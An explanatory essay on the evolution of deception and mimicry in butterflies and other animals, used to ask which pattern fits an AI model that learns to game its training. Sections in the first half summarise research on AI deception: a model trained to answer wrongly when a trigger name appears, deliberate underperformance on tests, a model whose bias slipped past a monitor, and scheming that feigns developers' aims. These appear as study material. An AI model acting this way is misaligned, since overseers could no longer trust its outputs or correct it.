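# How deception evolves in nature, and which pattern best fits an AI model that learns to game its training

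## What counts as deception in nature, and why its first step is hard to explain

In biology, deception is an interaction in which one organism benefits because another responds as if something false were true. It occurs in insects, fish, birds, mammals and flowering plants. Many hoverflies, for example, have the black and yellow bands of a wasp but no sting, and birds that avoid wasps tend to avoid these hoverflies too. Biologists call the hoverfly the mimic and the wasp the model species. The bird is the receiver, the animal that reads the signal and acts on it.

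None of this requires the hoverfly to intend anything. It can't choose its bands, and it presumably has no idea that wasps exist.

### A definition without intentions

The biologists Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, define deception by its effects. They start from an earlier definition by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell and add a condition about benefit. Deception occurs when:

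1. a receiver registers some signal Y from a signaller;
2. the receiver's response benefits the signaller, and would be the right response if Y meant X; and
3. X is false on this occasion.

For the hoverfly, Y is the banding, X is "this insect can sting", and the response is to leave the insect alone. The same scheme covers behaviour, such as when an animal gives an alarm call with no predator near and gains something when its neighbours run.

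Mitchell's original version lacked the benefit condition, so it could not separate deception from a mistake. An animal that mistakes a falling branch for a hawk and gives an alarm call also sends its neighbours running for no reason. Mitchell was uneasy about mentioning benefit because the idea comes from human affairs. Searcy and Nowicki reply that it has a plain meaning in evolutionary biology: an action benefits an individual if it raises that individual's fitness, the representation of its genes in later generations. A false alarm therefore counts as deceit if it benefits the caller, and otherwise as an error.

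Biologists infer what a signal means to its receivers from what usually accompanies it and how receivers usually respond. Banded insects often sting, and birds avoid them, so to a bird the bands mean a sting. Deception therefore depends on the signal being honest in other cases. If no banded insect ever stung, birds would miss food by avoiding them, and selection would favour birds that ignored the bands.

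The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a way to measure this, which Artiga and Paternotte (2017) describe and then criticise in *Deception*. The information a signal carries about a state of the world is the base-2 logarithm of the state's probability given the signal divided by its probability beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that one flying insect in ten is a wasp, but eight in ten of the banded ones are. The bands raise the probability of a wasp from 0.1 to 0.8, an eightfold rise, which is 3 bits. If the bird is looking at a hoverfly, those 3 bits favour a false conclusion, and Skyrms counts them as misinformation.

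Artiga and Paternotte object to two parts of the standard definition. First, they doubt that all mimics send signals. A sea dragon that looks like seaweed succeeds when other animals don't react to it, whereas on a widely used definition a signal works because the receiver has evolved a response to it. Second, they want to drop the benefit condition and ask only whether a trait has the function of misinforming. That may well be the better definition, but it changes little about the question of how deception begins, since a trait that never benefited its bearers would have been unlikely to spread by selection.

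### Batesian and Müllerian mimicry

The hoverfly is a Batesian mimic, a harmless species that deceives predators by resembling a harmful one. Batesian mimicry is named after the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who in 1862 described Amazonian butterflies that closely resembled foul-tasting species from a different family. It works best when the mimics are scarce. The more hoverflies there are for each wasp, the more often birds find that a banded insect is safe to eat, and the less the bands protect either species. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, in which how well a form does depends on how common it is.

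Bates had also noticed foul-tasting butterflies that resembled each other, which made less sense to him, since each could warn off birds by itself. The German naturalist Fritz Müller offered an explanation in 1878. Suppose birds have to attack 100 butterflies with a given pattern before they learn to avoid it. Two foul-tasting species, one of 2,000 butterflies and one of 8,000, lose 100 each if their patterns differ. If they look alike, the rarer species loses only about 20 and the more common one about 80. The rarer species saves 80 butterflies, or 4% of its population, and the more common one saves 20, or 0.25%, so the rarer species gains 16 times as much relative to its size.

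In Müllerian mimicry, two or more harmful species share a warning signal, and the signal is honest. A bird that takes either butterfly for a foul-tasting one is right. Müllerian mimicry still belongs in a discussion of deception because evolving a resemblance to another species' warning pattern raises the same difficulty as it does for the hoverfly.

### The fitness valley

Biologists often assume that mimics such as the hoverfly evolved from drab ancestors that predators mostly overlooked, though not every mimic need have started this way. If a mutation gave one drab fly faint yellow bands, birds would spot it more easily than they spot its relatives, but it wouldn't look enough like a wasp to put them off. As *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2009) describes the problem, such an intermediate may get the benefits of neither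 camouflage nor mimicry. If so, selection removes it before a convincing mimic can evolve.

Biologists usually draw this as a fitness landscape, an idea Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Every possible form of the organism has a place on a map, with similar forms close together, and the height at each place is the fitness of that form. Camouflage is one peak and convincing mimicry is another, perhaps a higher one. The low ground between them is a fitness valley, where intermediate forms do worse than the forms on either side.

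Natural selection has no foresight, so it does not carry a population through a less fit stage to reach a fitter one. Suppose 60% of camouflaged flies survive the season, compared with 40% of half-banded flies and 80% of good mimics. Half-banded flies are a step toward good mimicry, but selection acts against them because they survive less often than camouflaged flies. *Peaks and Valleys*, a chapter in a book from the University of Chicago Press, describes populations stuck in this way on a lower fitness peak when a higher one exists, and calls this the curse of adaptive evolution.

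According to the well-known two-step hypothesis, a single large mutation carries the mimic across the valley, and small ones then improve the resemblance. In some places, there may also be no valley to cross. An intermediate form's fitness depends on how receivers respond to it, and receivers generalize, treating a new signal like a similar one they already know. Where the model species is common and dangerous, a predator risks more by testing a doubtful lookalike, so a cruder resemblance may be enough. Kikuchi and Pfennig found some support for this with clay replicas of snakes. Where venomous coral snakes were rare, predators attacked intermediate mimics more than either camouflaged or fully mimetic replicas, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Where coral snakes were common, they found no such difference.

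Honest signals may also have to cross a fitness valley to evolve. Bright colours would help a foul-tasting insect if predators already knew what the colours meant, but the first bright individuals appear among predators that don't. In *Crossing the valley of non-intimidating conspicuousness*, Topper and Kolodny (2023) treat this old puzzle about warning colours as a case of valley crossing, where the prey is already easy to see but predators don't yet avoid it.

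Müllerian mimics, whose warning signals are true, face a version of the problem even when predators already know both the old pattern and the new one. In *Crossing fitness valleys*, Arias, le Poul and colleagues (2016) put out more than 5,000 paper butterflies in northern Peru, some with the local warning patterns of a foul-tasting species and some with patterns in between. Predators attacked the in-between forms about twice as often as the local ones. In-between forms were better protected the more closely they resembled a familiar pattern, at least when the measure of resemblance accounted for colour vision, so selection could favour gradual change towards that pattern. The first step therefore seems hard because a signal depends on the receiver's response, whether or not the signal is true.

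### Levels of deception

The examples so far have mostly involved patterns on the deceiver's body. But plenty of deception is behaviour, and some of it is flexible enough to look planned. Mitchell sorted these cases into four levels in 1986, and the philosopher Courtland goes through each level in *Detecting Animal Deception* (2015).

At level one, the deception is a fixed appearance or action. Some flowers resemble a female bee, and males that try to mate with them carry off pollen. The flower keeps this appearance all its life, however bees respond to it, and only selection over generations can change it.

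At level two, an animal deceives only in response to a trigger. An angler fish has a worm-like lure between its eyes, and it moves the lure only when prey is near. All normal members of the species do this without learning it.

At level three, the animal learns. A dog that got more petting while it limped may start limping when people are around. It has learned to link an act with a result, and it can do this without thinking about what its owner believes. Courtland points out that the owner might as well be a complicated object as far as the dog's behaviour is concerned.

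Level four is deception in the everyday human sense. The animal plans, it adjusts the plan to what the receiver has done and is doing, and it means to leave the receiver with a false belief. People do this. Whether any other animal does is an open question, largely because a level-three explanation is so hard to rule out. (Mitchell later expanded the scheme to six levels, with a place for pretence just before intentional deception.)

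Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, apply this framework to AI in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They keep the fixed kind, which they call passive, and the planned kind, which they call complex or tactical, but merge levels two and three into one category, conditioned deception. They argue that the biological line between inborn and learned behaviour has no obvious counterpart in a language model, since all of the model's behaviour comes from some part of training. Their example of conditioned deception is a language model that developers have trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. A tactical deceiver would be an AI system that deliberately does badly on a test because it reasons that a poor score makes its release more likely.

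Primatologists use the term "tactical deception" for a normally honest act that, used in an unusual context, misleads another individual to the actor's benefit. This definition doesn't specify what the actor understands. Smith and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for acts chosen because of their effect on another's state of mind.

Telling conditioned from tactical deception is hard in machines as well. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model trained to summarise loan applications. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model ended up describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It might have worked out how to conceal its bias, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording, and the output would look the same either way. Smith and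 colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they want further investigation before anyone decides. For a dog that whines at the door in order to play outside, they suggest watching whether it keeps whining once its owner is plainly sceptical, which would be some evidence of conditioning.

### Training gaming and scheming

Developers train an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring its outputs, and adjusting its internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward, and the process that assigns it is called the grader. Like the bird, the grader is a receiver, because it responds to what the AI model produces and can respond wrongly.

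Training gaming means aiming for high reward in training itself, whatever the further motive. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies the term to AI models that understand the process training them, which he calls situational awareness. A model that scores well only because it is disposed to do what its users want is not gaming its training.

An AI model is scheming when it games its training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It performs well because doing so serves that plan, and it pretends to share its developers' aims on tests meant to reveal its motives. This makes a schemer hard to distinguish from a model that really has those aims.

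Training adjusts a model little by little, and Carlsmith asks whether steps that small, each of them improving reward, could ever turn a model that doesn't scheme into one that does. A biologist would recognise the question. Which account of how deception begins in nature, then, best matches the way a trained AI model might come to game its training? The candidates are:

- One large change produces a rough resemblance, and small changes then refine it.
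- Deception builds up through many small steps, each of them useful when it appears.
- The deceptive signal exploits a preference or response that the receiver already had, which biologists call sensory exploitation.
- An individual discovers within its own lifetime that an honest act, used out of its usual context, misleads others to its advantage.
- The deceiver first comes to hold a false belief itself and misleads others better for it, as the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed for human beings.

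## Mathematical models of how mimicry begins

Biologists have argued over the first step of mimicry for more than a century. In the early 1900s, they had just rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, and many took it to mean that new forms appear in sudden jumps. In 1915 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett applied this idea to butterflies. He thought that a mimetic pattern appears more or less complete in one mutation, and that predators only preserve a resemblance that has already arisen by chance. The geneticist John Turner, in *Mimicry* (1984), says such a mutation has to land "bang on target".

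In 1927, the statistician Ronald Fisher replied that small changes were enough. The entomologist Alexander Nicholson replied the same year with a compromise, now called the two-step hypothesis, in which a large change is followed by smaller refinements. Most mathematical models since then have been part of this dispute.

### Punnett, Fisher and Nicholson

Punnett's best evidence came from *Papilio polytes*, an Asian swallowtail whose females come in three forms. One looks like the male, and the other two resemble two different foul-tasting butterflies. Breeding experiments had shown that just two genes account for these differences. Punnett reasoned that if a mimetic form had evolved from the male-like one in small steps, crosses between the two should bring back some of the intermediate forms, as crosses between pink and wild purple sweet peas do. The butterfly crosses produced no intermediates.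 Punnett also doubted that birds could drive such gradual change. They would have to be careless enough to mistake a crude mimic for the model species, yet observant enough to attack a good mimic because of tiny flaws.

Fisher (1927), in *On Some Objections to Mimicry Theory; Statistical and Genetic*, answered the genetic argument by pointing out that a gene can act as a switch between two forms while other genes change what each form looks like. In some fish, for example, a single gene decides an individual's sex, but nobody concludes that the first female, with all her adaptations, arose from a male in a single step.

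Fisher also cited an experiment on hooded rats, whose black and white pattern behaves in crosses as the effect of a single gene. By selective breeding, the geneticist William Castle obtained hooded rats that were almost entirely black and others almost entirely white. To test whether the hooded gene itself had changed, researchers crossed the selected rats with ordinary solid-coloured ones and bred from the offspring until hooded rats reappeared. If the gene had changed, the hooded grandchildren of the dark line would have been as dark as that line. They were less dark, so other genes, which biologists call modifiers, must have altered the pattern. In the same way, a switch gene in *Papilio polytes* could have first produced a poor likeness that modifiers later improved.

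Fisher still had to show that gradual change would move one species towards the other's pattern. Suppose A and B are equally foul-tasting species and A is more common. The entomologist Guy Marshall had argued in 1908 that A could never evolve towards B, because a mutant of A that looked like B would exchange a warning pattern that birds know well for one they know less well. Fisher accepted this for a mutant that no longer resembles its own species, but not for smaller deviations. For every A that looks slightly more like B, there is about one that differs just as much in the opposite direction. Both lose the same protection by looking less like a typical A, but birds will sometimes mistake the first for B and never the second. Selection therefore favours the first, and the average A moves towards B.

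The argument depends on birds making mistakes. Fisher assumed that their impressions of a butterfly scatter around its true appearance in roughly a bell-shaped curve, as human measurement errors do. The argument does not determine how strong the pull towards B is. If birds almost never confuse the two species, the pull exists but could be too weak to matter.

Under the two-step hypothesis, the first mutation only has to produce a likeness, however rough, that protects its bearer better than the original pattern did. According to Turner, the geneticists Philip Sheppard and E. B. Ford both adopted the hypothesis in the 1960s.

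### Turner's version of the two-step hypothesis

Turner added an account of what makes a mutation large. For mimicry, a mutation is large if it changes the pattern so much that it loses the protection it had before. How much change that takes depends on how widely predators generalize. Birds avoid a pattern less as it looks less like the one they know, but their avoidance extends further if their experience with that one was very unpleasant. Geneticists, by contrast, tend to call a gene "major" if they can detect its effects in a cross, which depends on their skill in genetic analysis.

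Once a mutant looks enough like the model species to gain some protection, small changes can improve the resemblance. Turner simulated this gradual phase on a programmable calculator, with two butterfly species that varied in their number of white spots. The harmless mimic averaged two spots and the foul-tasting model species three, and birds that had eaten one butterfly also changed their response to those with one spot more or fewer. In one generation the mimic's average rose from 2.00 to 2.22 spots, and the model species' from 3.00 to 3.12. The model species evolved away from its mimic because harmless lookalikes reduced its protection, but the mimic was catching up. When both species were foul-tasting, each moved 0.028 spots towards the other, which closed the gap about half as fast.

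Turner thought the model species could not easily escape its mimics through a sudden, large change in its own pattern. A butterfly with a new pattern would be rare, so birds wouldn't recognise it and would try to eat it.

Turner thought some mimicry could evolve without a leap. A plain green insect could come to resemble a leaf in small steps, since it would stay hidden at each one. Gradual evolution is harder for mimics that have to give up camouflage, and Turner saw a sign of this in caterpillars. Some caterpillars mimic snakes, but only camouflaged ones, and caterpillars very rarely mimic brightly coloured, foul-tasting species.

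Turner also allowed that Punnett's view might sometimes be right. A single mutation might produce a refined pattern if it reactivated a developmental pathway that selection had already refined in an ancestor. Accurate mimicry from one mutation would then be less improbable, but only because the gradual refinement had happened earlier.

### Two signals and the valley between them

A small calculation shows how leaps and small steps can both be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose a warning signal varies along a single line, say from narrow bands to broad ones. Species A sits at 0 on this line and species B at a distance d. Predators have learned to avoid both, and the protection of an insect at position x is

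protection = exp(−x²/2s²) + h × exp(−(x − d)²/2s²)

Each term is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the signal predators know. The width s measures how widely predators generalize. An insect whose signal is a distance s from a familiar one gets about 61% of that signal's protection, and an insect at 3s gets about 1%. The number h is the height of B's peak relative to A's.

When h = 1, the two peaks are equal. Each bell curve is domed within a distance s of its centre and flares outward beyond that. If d is less than 2s, the point halfway between A and B lies under both domes, which add up to a single larger dome, so an A can evolve towards B without ever losing protection. A valley exists only if d exceeds 2s. If these equal peaks are far apart, a mutant of A that leaps towards B can at best be as well protected as A, and only by landing on B's pattern, much as Punnett supposed.

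If the signals are 4s apart and B's peak is three times as high as A's, perhaps because B is more common or tastes worse, a typical A has a protection of 1. As the pattern moves towards B, protection falls to about 0.45 at 1.6s and doesn't return to 1 until about 2.5s. A mutant must therefore leap about 2.5s to be as well protected as its parents. The leap needn't be accurate, because any pattern between about 2.5s and 5.5s gives at least that much protection. From there, protection rises all the way to B, so small steps can cover the rest, as in Nicholson's compromise.

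The height of B's peak also affects gradual change. With h = 3, a valley exists only if d exceeds about 2.8s. A more formidable model species therefore widens the range of appearances at which a mutant can succeed in a single large step, and also allows small steps to cover a somewhat larger difference.

### A spectrum of predators

So far every predator has generalized equally widely. Real communities contain many kinds of predators, and there is no reason to expect them all to be equally discriminating. Suppose some of them generalize three times as widely, with a width of 3s instead of s. For these predators A and B are only 1.33 widths apart, and protection climbs steadily as an A becomes more like B. Predators with narrow curves still punish the intermediates, so the outcome depends on the mixture:

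| Share of predators that generalize widely | Protection lost at the bottom of the valley | Leap needed to match the parents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 2.5s |
| One in five | 23% | 2.1s |
| Half | less than 0.1% | 0.4s |

Predators that generalize widely also strengthen the pull that Fisher described. When all predators have narrow curves, a deviant A that is half an s closer to B than usual has less than 1% more protection than one that is half an s further away. When half the predators generalize widely, it has 19% more.

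The biologists Alexandra Balogh and Olof Leimar defended Fisher along these lines in 2005. They simulated communities of predators with two foul-tasting types of prey whose appearance could evolve. With a single kind of predator, the prey types converged gradually if they began fairly alike. When some predators generalized more widely than others, the prey types also converged from very different starting points. Turner had written that two groups of species with very distinct warning patterns could not converge in small steps, because birds would never mistake one for the other. Balogh and Leimar in effect reply that birds that generalize widely will make that mistake.

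This works better for Müllerian mimicry than for a harmless fly that starts out drab. The protection of a foul-tasting species comes from what predators have learned about it, so if the whole species changes slightly, its peak moves too. Camouflage depends on the background, so its peak stays fixed when the species changes. A predator that generalizes widely about wasps may also spot a fly against a leaf as well as any other predator does. If the left-hand curve in the example stands for camouflage and keeps its width s for all predators, the half-and-half mixture still leaves a valley of about 13%, though this is far shallower than before.

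### Signals with several components

A wasp differs from a drab fly in colour, shape and movement as well as the width of its bands, and a mimic may need several of these traits. Franks and Sherratt (2006), in *The evolution of multi-component mimicry*, extended Balogh and Leimar's approach from single-component signals to signals with several components. They found that gradual evolution becomes less likely with each added component, unless predators generalize widely over all of them. The two-step hypothesis could explain Müllerian mimicry under every condition they tested.

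The geometry of the earlier example gives some idea why. When the two peaks are equal, predators that generalize widely, with width 3s, leave no valley as long as the signals are less than 6s apart. But if the signals differ by 4s in each of three independent components, the straight-line distance between them is 4s times the square root of 3, or about 6.9s, and the valley returns even for these predators.

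Franks and Sherratt concluded that gradual evolution is possible but that the two-step hypothesis applies more generally. That seems fair for the cases they modelled. How often the two-step hypothesis matters in nature depends on how many components of a signal predators attend to. If most birds look at colour and ignore the rest, a signal that seems complicated to a biologist may have only one component that affects the birds' choices.

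Two years later, researchers from both sides of this exchange reviewed the models together. In *Evolutionary Implications of the Form of Predator Generalization for Aposematic Signals*, Ruxton, Franks and colleagues (2008), including Balogh and Leimar, argued that the shape of the generalization curve can matter in some circumstances, in combination with how the prey vary. The small calculation can show one way this might happen. A bell curve is nearly flat at the top, so an insect that deviates slightly from the typical pattern loses almost no protection. If the curve instead comes to a sharp point and falls away exponentially on either side, protection drops immediately with any deviation, and two equal peaks always have a valley between them, however close they are.

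Ruxton and colleagues also showed that Fisher's gradual process is particularly efficient in populations with plenty of standing genetic variation (inherited differences that are already present). Selection can then act on many slightly deviant individuals before new mutations arise.

### Feature saltation

The two-step hypothesis also has trouble when there are several components. In the example with three, a mutant that copied only B's colour would still be about 5.7s away from B, so predators with the narrow curve would give it essentially none of B's protection. To get close enough in one leap, the mutant would have to change in several ways at once. A single mutation is unlikely to do that, and several suitable mutations are even less likely to occur together.

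Gamberale-Stille, Balogh and colleagues (2012) proposed a solution in *Feature saltation and the evolution of mimicry*. "Saltation" means a sudden evolutionary jump. They suggested that predators often sort prey into categories by particular features, rather than comparing whole appearances, with a rule such as "leave yellow insects alone". The first mutation then needs to copy only one feature, provided predators use that feature to classify prey as unsuitable. Predators that follow this rule would avoid a fly that a mutation had turned yellow, whatever its shape, and smaller changes could later improve the rest of the resemblance.

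Gamberale-Stille and colleagues supported the idea with evolutionary simulations and worked out what the first stage might have looked like in some important examples of Batesian mimicry. The idea also helps explain Müllerian mimicry. In simulations where virtual predators both sorted prey by features and generalized over their whole appearance, an initial leap in one feature made it easier for the other traits to follow.

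The theory could also explain why so many mimics are imperfect. If predators sort prey into categories, a mimic that already passes as the model species may gain little from resembling it more closely. This partly answers Punnett's complaint that birds would have to be both careless and sharp, since a bird can be strict about one feature and hardly notice the others.

The theory's weak point is that it needs predators to use the right kind of rule, and a plausible reconstruction of a mimic's first stage is not evidence that the stage existed. However, experimenters can test the theory's prediction that crude mimics with the right feature should survive much better than equally crude ones without it.

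### Chance, and predators that change

Chance may also help a new pattern become established. In a very small population, a mildly harmful pattern can become common by luck, a process called genetic drift. If the pattern is a warning signal, predators then start to learn it, and it is no longer at a disadvantage. It may later spread to other populations. Mallet (2010), in *Shift happens! Shifting balance and the evolution of diversity in warning colour*, argues that some warning patterns of *Heliconius*, a group of foul-tasting American butterflies, may have originated this way. Sewall Wright, who introduced the fitness landscape, also proposed this idea.

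Mallet also notes critics' argument that such a shift can become extremely rare once a local population has more than about ten members, though other theoretical work allows for somewhat larger groups. Selection on *Heliconius* patterns is also strong, which makes drift less likely to prevail. Mallet still thinks drift may explain this case, but suggests that ordinary selection on individuals is perhaps the most likely source of new warning patterns in general. Drift would presumably help a harmless mimic even less, because if a partial mimic became common by chance, predators would learn that it was good to eat.

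Some simulations have produced mimicry without any initial likeness. In *Conditions for the evolution of mimicry*, Franks and Noble let several prey species evolve their appearance under attack from one abstract predator. The harmless species came to resemble the harmful one however different they were at the start. Two harmful species converged only if they already looked somewhat alike or a harmless species was also present. The harmless species probably converged from any starting point because edible prey without camouflage have no protection to lose. Once predators have learned to seek them out, almost any change of appearance helps, and they can keep changing until they happen to match the harmful species' pattern. A drab fly that predators mostly overlook could lose that protection by changing.

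Most of these models let predators learn but keep their way of perceiving prey fixed. *Heliconius* and its predators have had a long time to influence each other, as many other mimics and their predators must have. *Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational* describes simulations in which the predators' perception also evolves. Mimicry and the predators' specialization changed in a reversible cycle. Change was gradual while predators specialized, but the cycle as a whole went in jumps. When mimicry changes suddenly, the predators may therefore have changed the fitness landscape, and the mimic need not have leapt across a fixed valley.

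### What the models leave to measurement

The models rule out some strong claims. Fisher's gradual process can work, so a large difference between two patterns does not prove that a leap connected them. A leap can also succeed without producing an exact match, so the improbability of a perfect mutation is no argument against leaps. Which of these happened in a given species depends on quantities that the modellers had to assume, above all how widely predators generalize, how many features they use, and how much a single mutation can change.

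Experimenters can directly measure how predators behave, even towards forms that no longer exist or never did, as in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. Field biologists can check another assumption, that the model species' peak keeps its height. The peak sinks as harmless mimics become more common. In the example, a fall in height from three to one would shrink the range where a leaping mutant must land from 3s wide to almost a single point.

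Genes are the most direct evidence of how large the steps were. *Multi-Allelic Major Effect Genes Interact with Minor Effect QTLs* reports that a few genes with large effects and others with small effects control the colour pattern in one *Heliconius* species, and presents this as support for the two-step hypothesis. But as Fisher's point about switches implies, a gene that has a large effect today may have had a much smaller one when it first appeared.

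## Genetic studies of mimetic butterflies

Punnett could use crosses to count the genes behind a wing pattern, but he couldn't find out where they were or what they did. In these crosses, a breeder mates two forms, then mates the hybrids with each other. If the grandchildren fall into distinct classes in a simple ratio, such as three to one, a single gene probably accounts for the difference. If they form a smooth range of intermediates, many genes probably contribute.

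Geneticists now also track DNA markers, which are recognisable differences at known places along the chromosomes. Paired chromosomes swap segments in a process called recombination, which in butterflies happens only when sperm form, not eggs. The closer a marker is to a pattern gene, the more likely the two are to stay together. So if nearly all the grandchildren with red bands carry the same marker, a gene for red is probably near that marker.

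### Major genes and modifiers in *Heliconius erato*

The 2013 study *Multi-Allelic Major Effect Genes Interact with Minor Effect QTLs* did this on a large scale with *Heliconius erato*, which has more than 25 geographic races. The researchers crossed four races with the same close relative and scored 1,271 offspring from 15 crosses. Earlier breeders had described 22 colour-pattern genes in this species. Several turned out to be variants of the same few genes, and three regions of the genome accounted for most of the variation.

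One stretch contains the gene *optix*, which switches on red and orange. Another contains *WntA*, which affects how far black spreads across the forewing, covering the colours beneath. The third affects yellow and white markings, mostly on the hindwing, and for years biologists attributed its effects to the gene *cortex*. Each is a large-effect locus, a place in the genome where one variant greatly changes a trait.

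The researchers then measured the wings of 88 offspring from the most variable cross, instead of sorting them into classes, and found modifiers on other chromosomes. The two strongest modifiers of the amount of red in the forewing band explained about 15% and 10% of the variation. The region around *WntA* explained only about a third of the variation in the size of the band's large central patch, and some of the "minor" regions had about as much effect.

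These results fit the two-step hypothesis, but a cross measures the effects of today's variants and can't show the order in which they arose. The cross was also too small to distinguish one gene of large effect from several close together, as the researchers acknowledge for both *optix* and *WntA*.

### How *ivory* replaced *cortex*

Crosses locate genes only roughly because little recombination occurs in a few generations of breeding. The stretch they identified around *WntA* was about two million bases long, enough for hundreds of genes. Wild butterflies allow more precise mapping because their chromosomes have been swapping segments for many thousands of generations. In a genome-wide association study, researchers sequence many wild individuals and test whether each variable position in the genome matches the trait. Only positions very close to the responsible mutation should still match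 well.

There are two common sources of error. When researchers test millions of positions, some will match the wing pattern by chance, so they require a much stricter significance threshold. If all the yellow-banded butterflies come from one valley, any variant common in that valley will also seem to be associated with yellow bands. Researchers reduce this problem by correcting for how closely the individuals are related.

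Even a sharp genetic association identifies only a region of the genome, and the nearest known gene may not be the one that controls the trait. This happened with *cortex*. Researchers had traced colour differences to the region around it in 15 species of butterflies and moths, but disabling the gene produced only rare, small patches of altered colour.

Livraghi, Hanly and colleagues (2024), in *A long noncoding RNA at the cortex locus controls adaptive coloration*, found another gene, which they named *ivory*, overlapping the same stretch of DNA. Cells copy *ivory* into RNA but don't make a protein from it, and standard gene catalogues had missed it. The team used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable *ivory* in the eggs of five species. The treated butterflies grew up as mosaics of normal and altered patches, and dark scales in the altered patches became white or pale.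 The team also bred painted lady butterflies with both copies of *cortex* broken. These butterflies were infertile, but their wings looked normal.

Fandino, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *The ivory lncRNA regulates seasonal color patterns in buckeye butterflies*, showed that *ivory* can be finely adjusted. Deleting 17,000 bases at the start of the gene left butterflies with almost no pigment, while deleting 18 bases nearby left them faded but with most of their colours. Other deletions darkened the wings, or changed the dark red autumn colouring to something like the summer tan. Most of the deletions affected regulatory elements, stretches of DNA that control where, when and how strongly a gene is active. So a large-effect locus can also produce small effects, which matters when judging how large the first step was.

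### The supergene problem

A good mimic often needs several features at once. Mimetic females of the swallowtail *Papilio memnon* have altered wing colours, tails on the hindwings and yellow abdomens, but in crosses the offspring inherit all of these together, as if one gene controlled them. From the 1960s, the geneticists Cyril Clarke and Philip Sheppard explained such cases with a supergene, a stretch of genome that is inherited as a unit and controls several features of a trait. They proposed that it contained a separate gene for each feature.

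In 1975, Deborah and Brian Charlesworth worked on how such a cluster could evolve, and *The status of supergenes in the 21st century* (Charlesworth, 2015) goes through the argument. A first mutation makes some females rough mimics. They are easier to see than the original form, but predators avoid them as long as they are scarce, so both forms persist. A second mutation then adds, say, red spots, which improve a mimic's likeness but only attract attention to a non-mimic.

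How easily the red-spot mutation spreads depends on how close together the two genes are. If they are far apart, recombination keeps moving the mutation into non-mimics, so it can spread only if its benefit to mimics outweighs its harm to non-mimics. If they are close together, the mutation mostly stays in mimics, and a smaller benefit is enough.

For a simplified example, suppose each butterfly has one copy of each gene, a quarter of them are mimics, and both forms are doing equally well. The second mutation raises mimics' survival by 10% and lowers non-mimics' survival by 10%. If it arises on another chromosome, most of its carriers will soon be non-mimics, and it declines by about 4% per generation. If it arises close enough to the first gene that recombination separates them only 1% of the time, it spreads by about 9% per generation. With these numbers, it spreads whenever the recombination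 rate is below about 17%. To spread from another chromosome, it would need to raise mimics' survival by more than about 21%.

The genes therefore don't have to move together from different parts of the genome. Improvements may arise anywhere, but many of those far from the first gene disappear. Once both genes vary in the population, selection also favours anything that reduces recombination between them, since offspring with mismatched combinations do badly. An inversion, a stretch of chromosome flipped end to end, has this effect because it can't easily swap segments with an unflipped stretch, so everything inside it stays together.

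Charlesworth also describes a second possibility, close to what Fisher proposed for switch genes. If the red-spot mutation has an effect only in butterflies that already carry the first mutation, it does not harm non-mimics. It can then spread through the whole species whichever chromosome it is on, and selection does not favor a cluster. Once it has spread, crosses within the species would reveal only the first gene, because every butterfly would carry the red-spot mutation.

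### One gene with many switches

The two accounts predict different patterns in DNA. A cluster of genes inherited together should carry along the unrelated genes between them, so the mimetic and non-mimetic chromosomes should differ across a long stretch. In *Papilio polytes*, the species that Punnett and Fisher argued over, two research teams found strong differences at a single gene, *doublesex*, and much weaker ones in its neighbours. *doublesex* guides sexual development in insects, which may help explain why only females of this species are mimics. When researchers reduce its activity in part of a mimetic female's wing, that area develops the non-mimetic pattern.

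Similarly, a single gene, *doublesex*, accounts for much of the mimicry in *Papilio memnon* that seemed to come from a cluster of genes. *doublesex Controls Both Hindwing and Abdominal Mimicry Traits* reports that the gene controls features of both the hindwing and the abdomen. A gene that guides development can affect many parts of the body, so the number of features a mimic has copied is a poor guide to the number of genes that produce them.

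But mimicry controlled by a single gene can still have required several mutations. VanKuren, Sheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Functional genetic elements of a butterfly mimicry supergene*, studied *Papilio alphenor*, which biologists until recently counted as part of *Papilio polytes*. The mimetic and non-mimetic versions of its *doublesex* gene make nearly identical proteins, but in mimetic females the gene becomes far more active in the wings early in the pupal stage. The team looked for regulatory elements that could cause this and found six that only the mimetic version has. When they deleted the six one at a time, four of the deletions produced females with patches of non-mimetic pattern, so each of those four elements seems to be essential.

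The elements lie within an inversion about 150,000 bases long. The *doublesex* protein binds to five of them, so the gene probably boosts its own activity. The protein also seems to act directly on a handful of genes elsewhere in the genome. These genes would behave like the modifiers in Charlesworth's second account, since they respond to a signal that only mimetic females produce. VanKuren and colleagues still call the region a supergene, but in a newer sense, because the parts inherited together are mostly regulatory elements of one gene, not the several genes that Clarke and Sheppard expected.

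An inversion may not be necessary for *doublesex* to work as a switch. Sheikh, Doellman and colleagues (2025), in *A shared gene but distinct dynamics regulate mimicry polymorphisms*, reduced the gene's activity in *Papilio memnon* and two close relatives. In all three, the treated parts of female wings came to look like male wings, which shows that the gene works as a switch in these species, yet none of them has an inversion at *doublesex*. In one of them, *Papilio lowii*, the gene's activity also lacks the large early peak seen in *Papilio alphenor*. Biologists don't yet know whether these butterflies inherited the switch from a common ancestor or evolved it more than once.

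### The inversions of *Heliconius numata*

*Heliconius numata* looks more like the classical supergene. In most *Heliconius* species, all the butterflies in one place share a pattern, and several unlinked genes control its parts. Up to seven forms of *Heliconius numata* can fly together, and a single region, called *P*, determines almost all of the difference between them. *Unravelling the genes forming the wing pattern supergene in the polymorphic butterfly* describes two neighbouring inversions in *P*, 400,000 and 180,000 bases long. A chromosome has the ancestral gene order, the first inversion alone, or both inversions. Each inversion contains more than a dozen genes. The first contains *ivory*, and it is uncertain how many of the other genes affect the wings.

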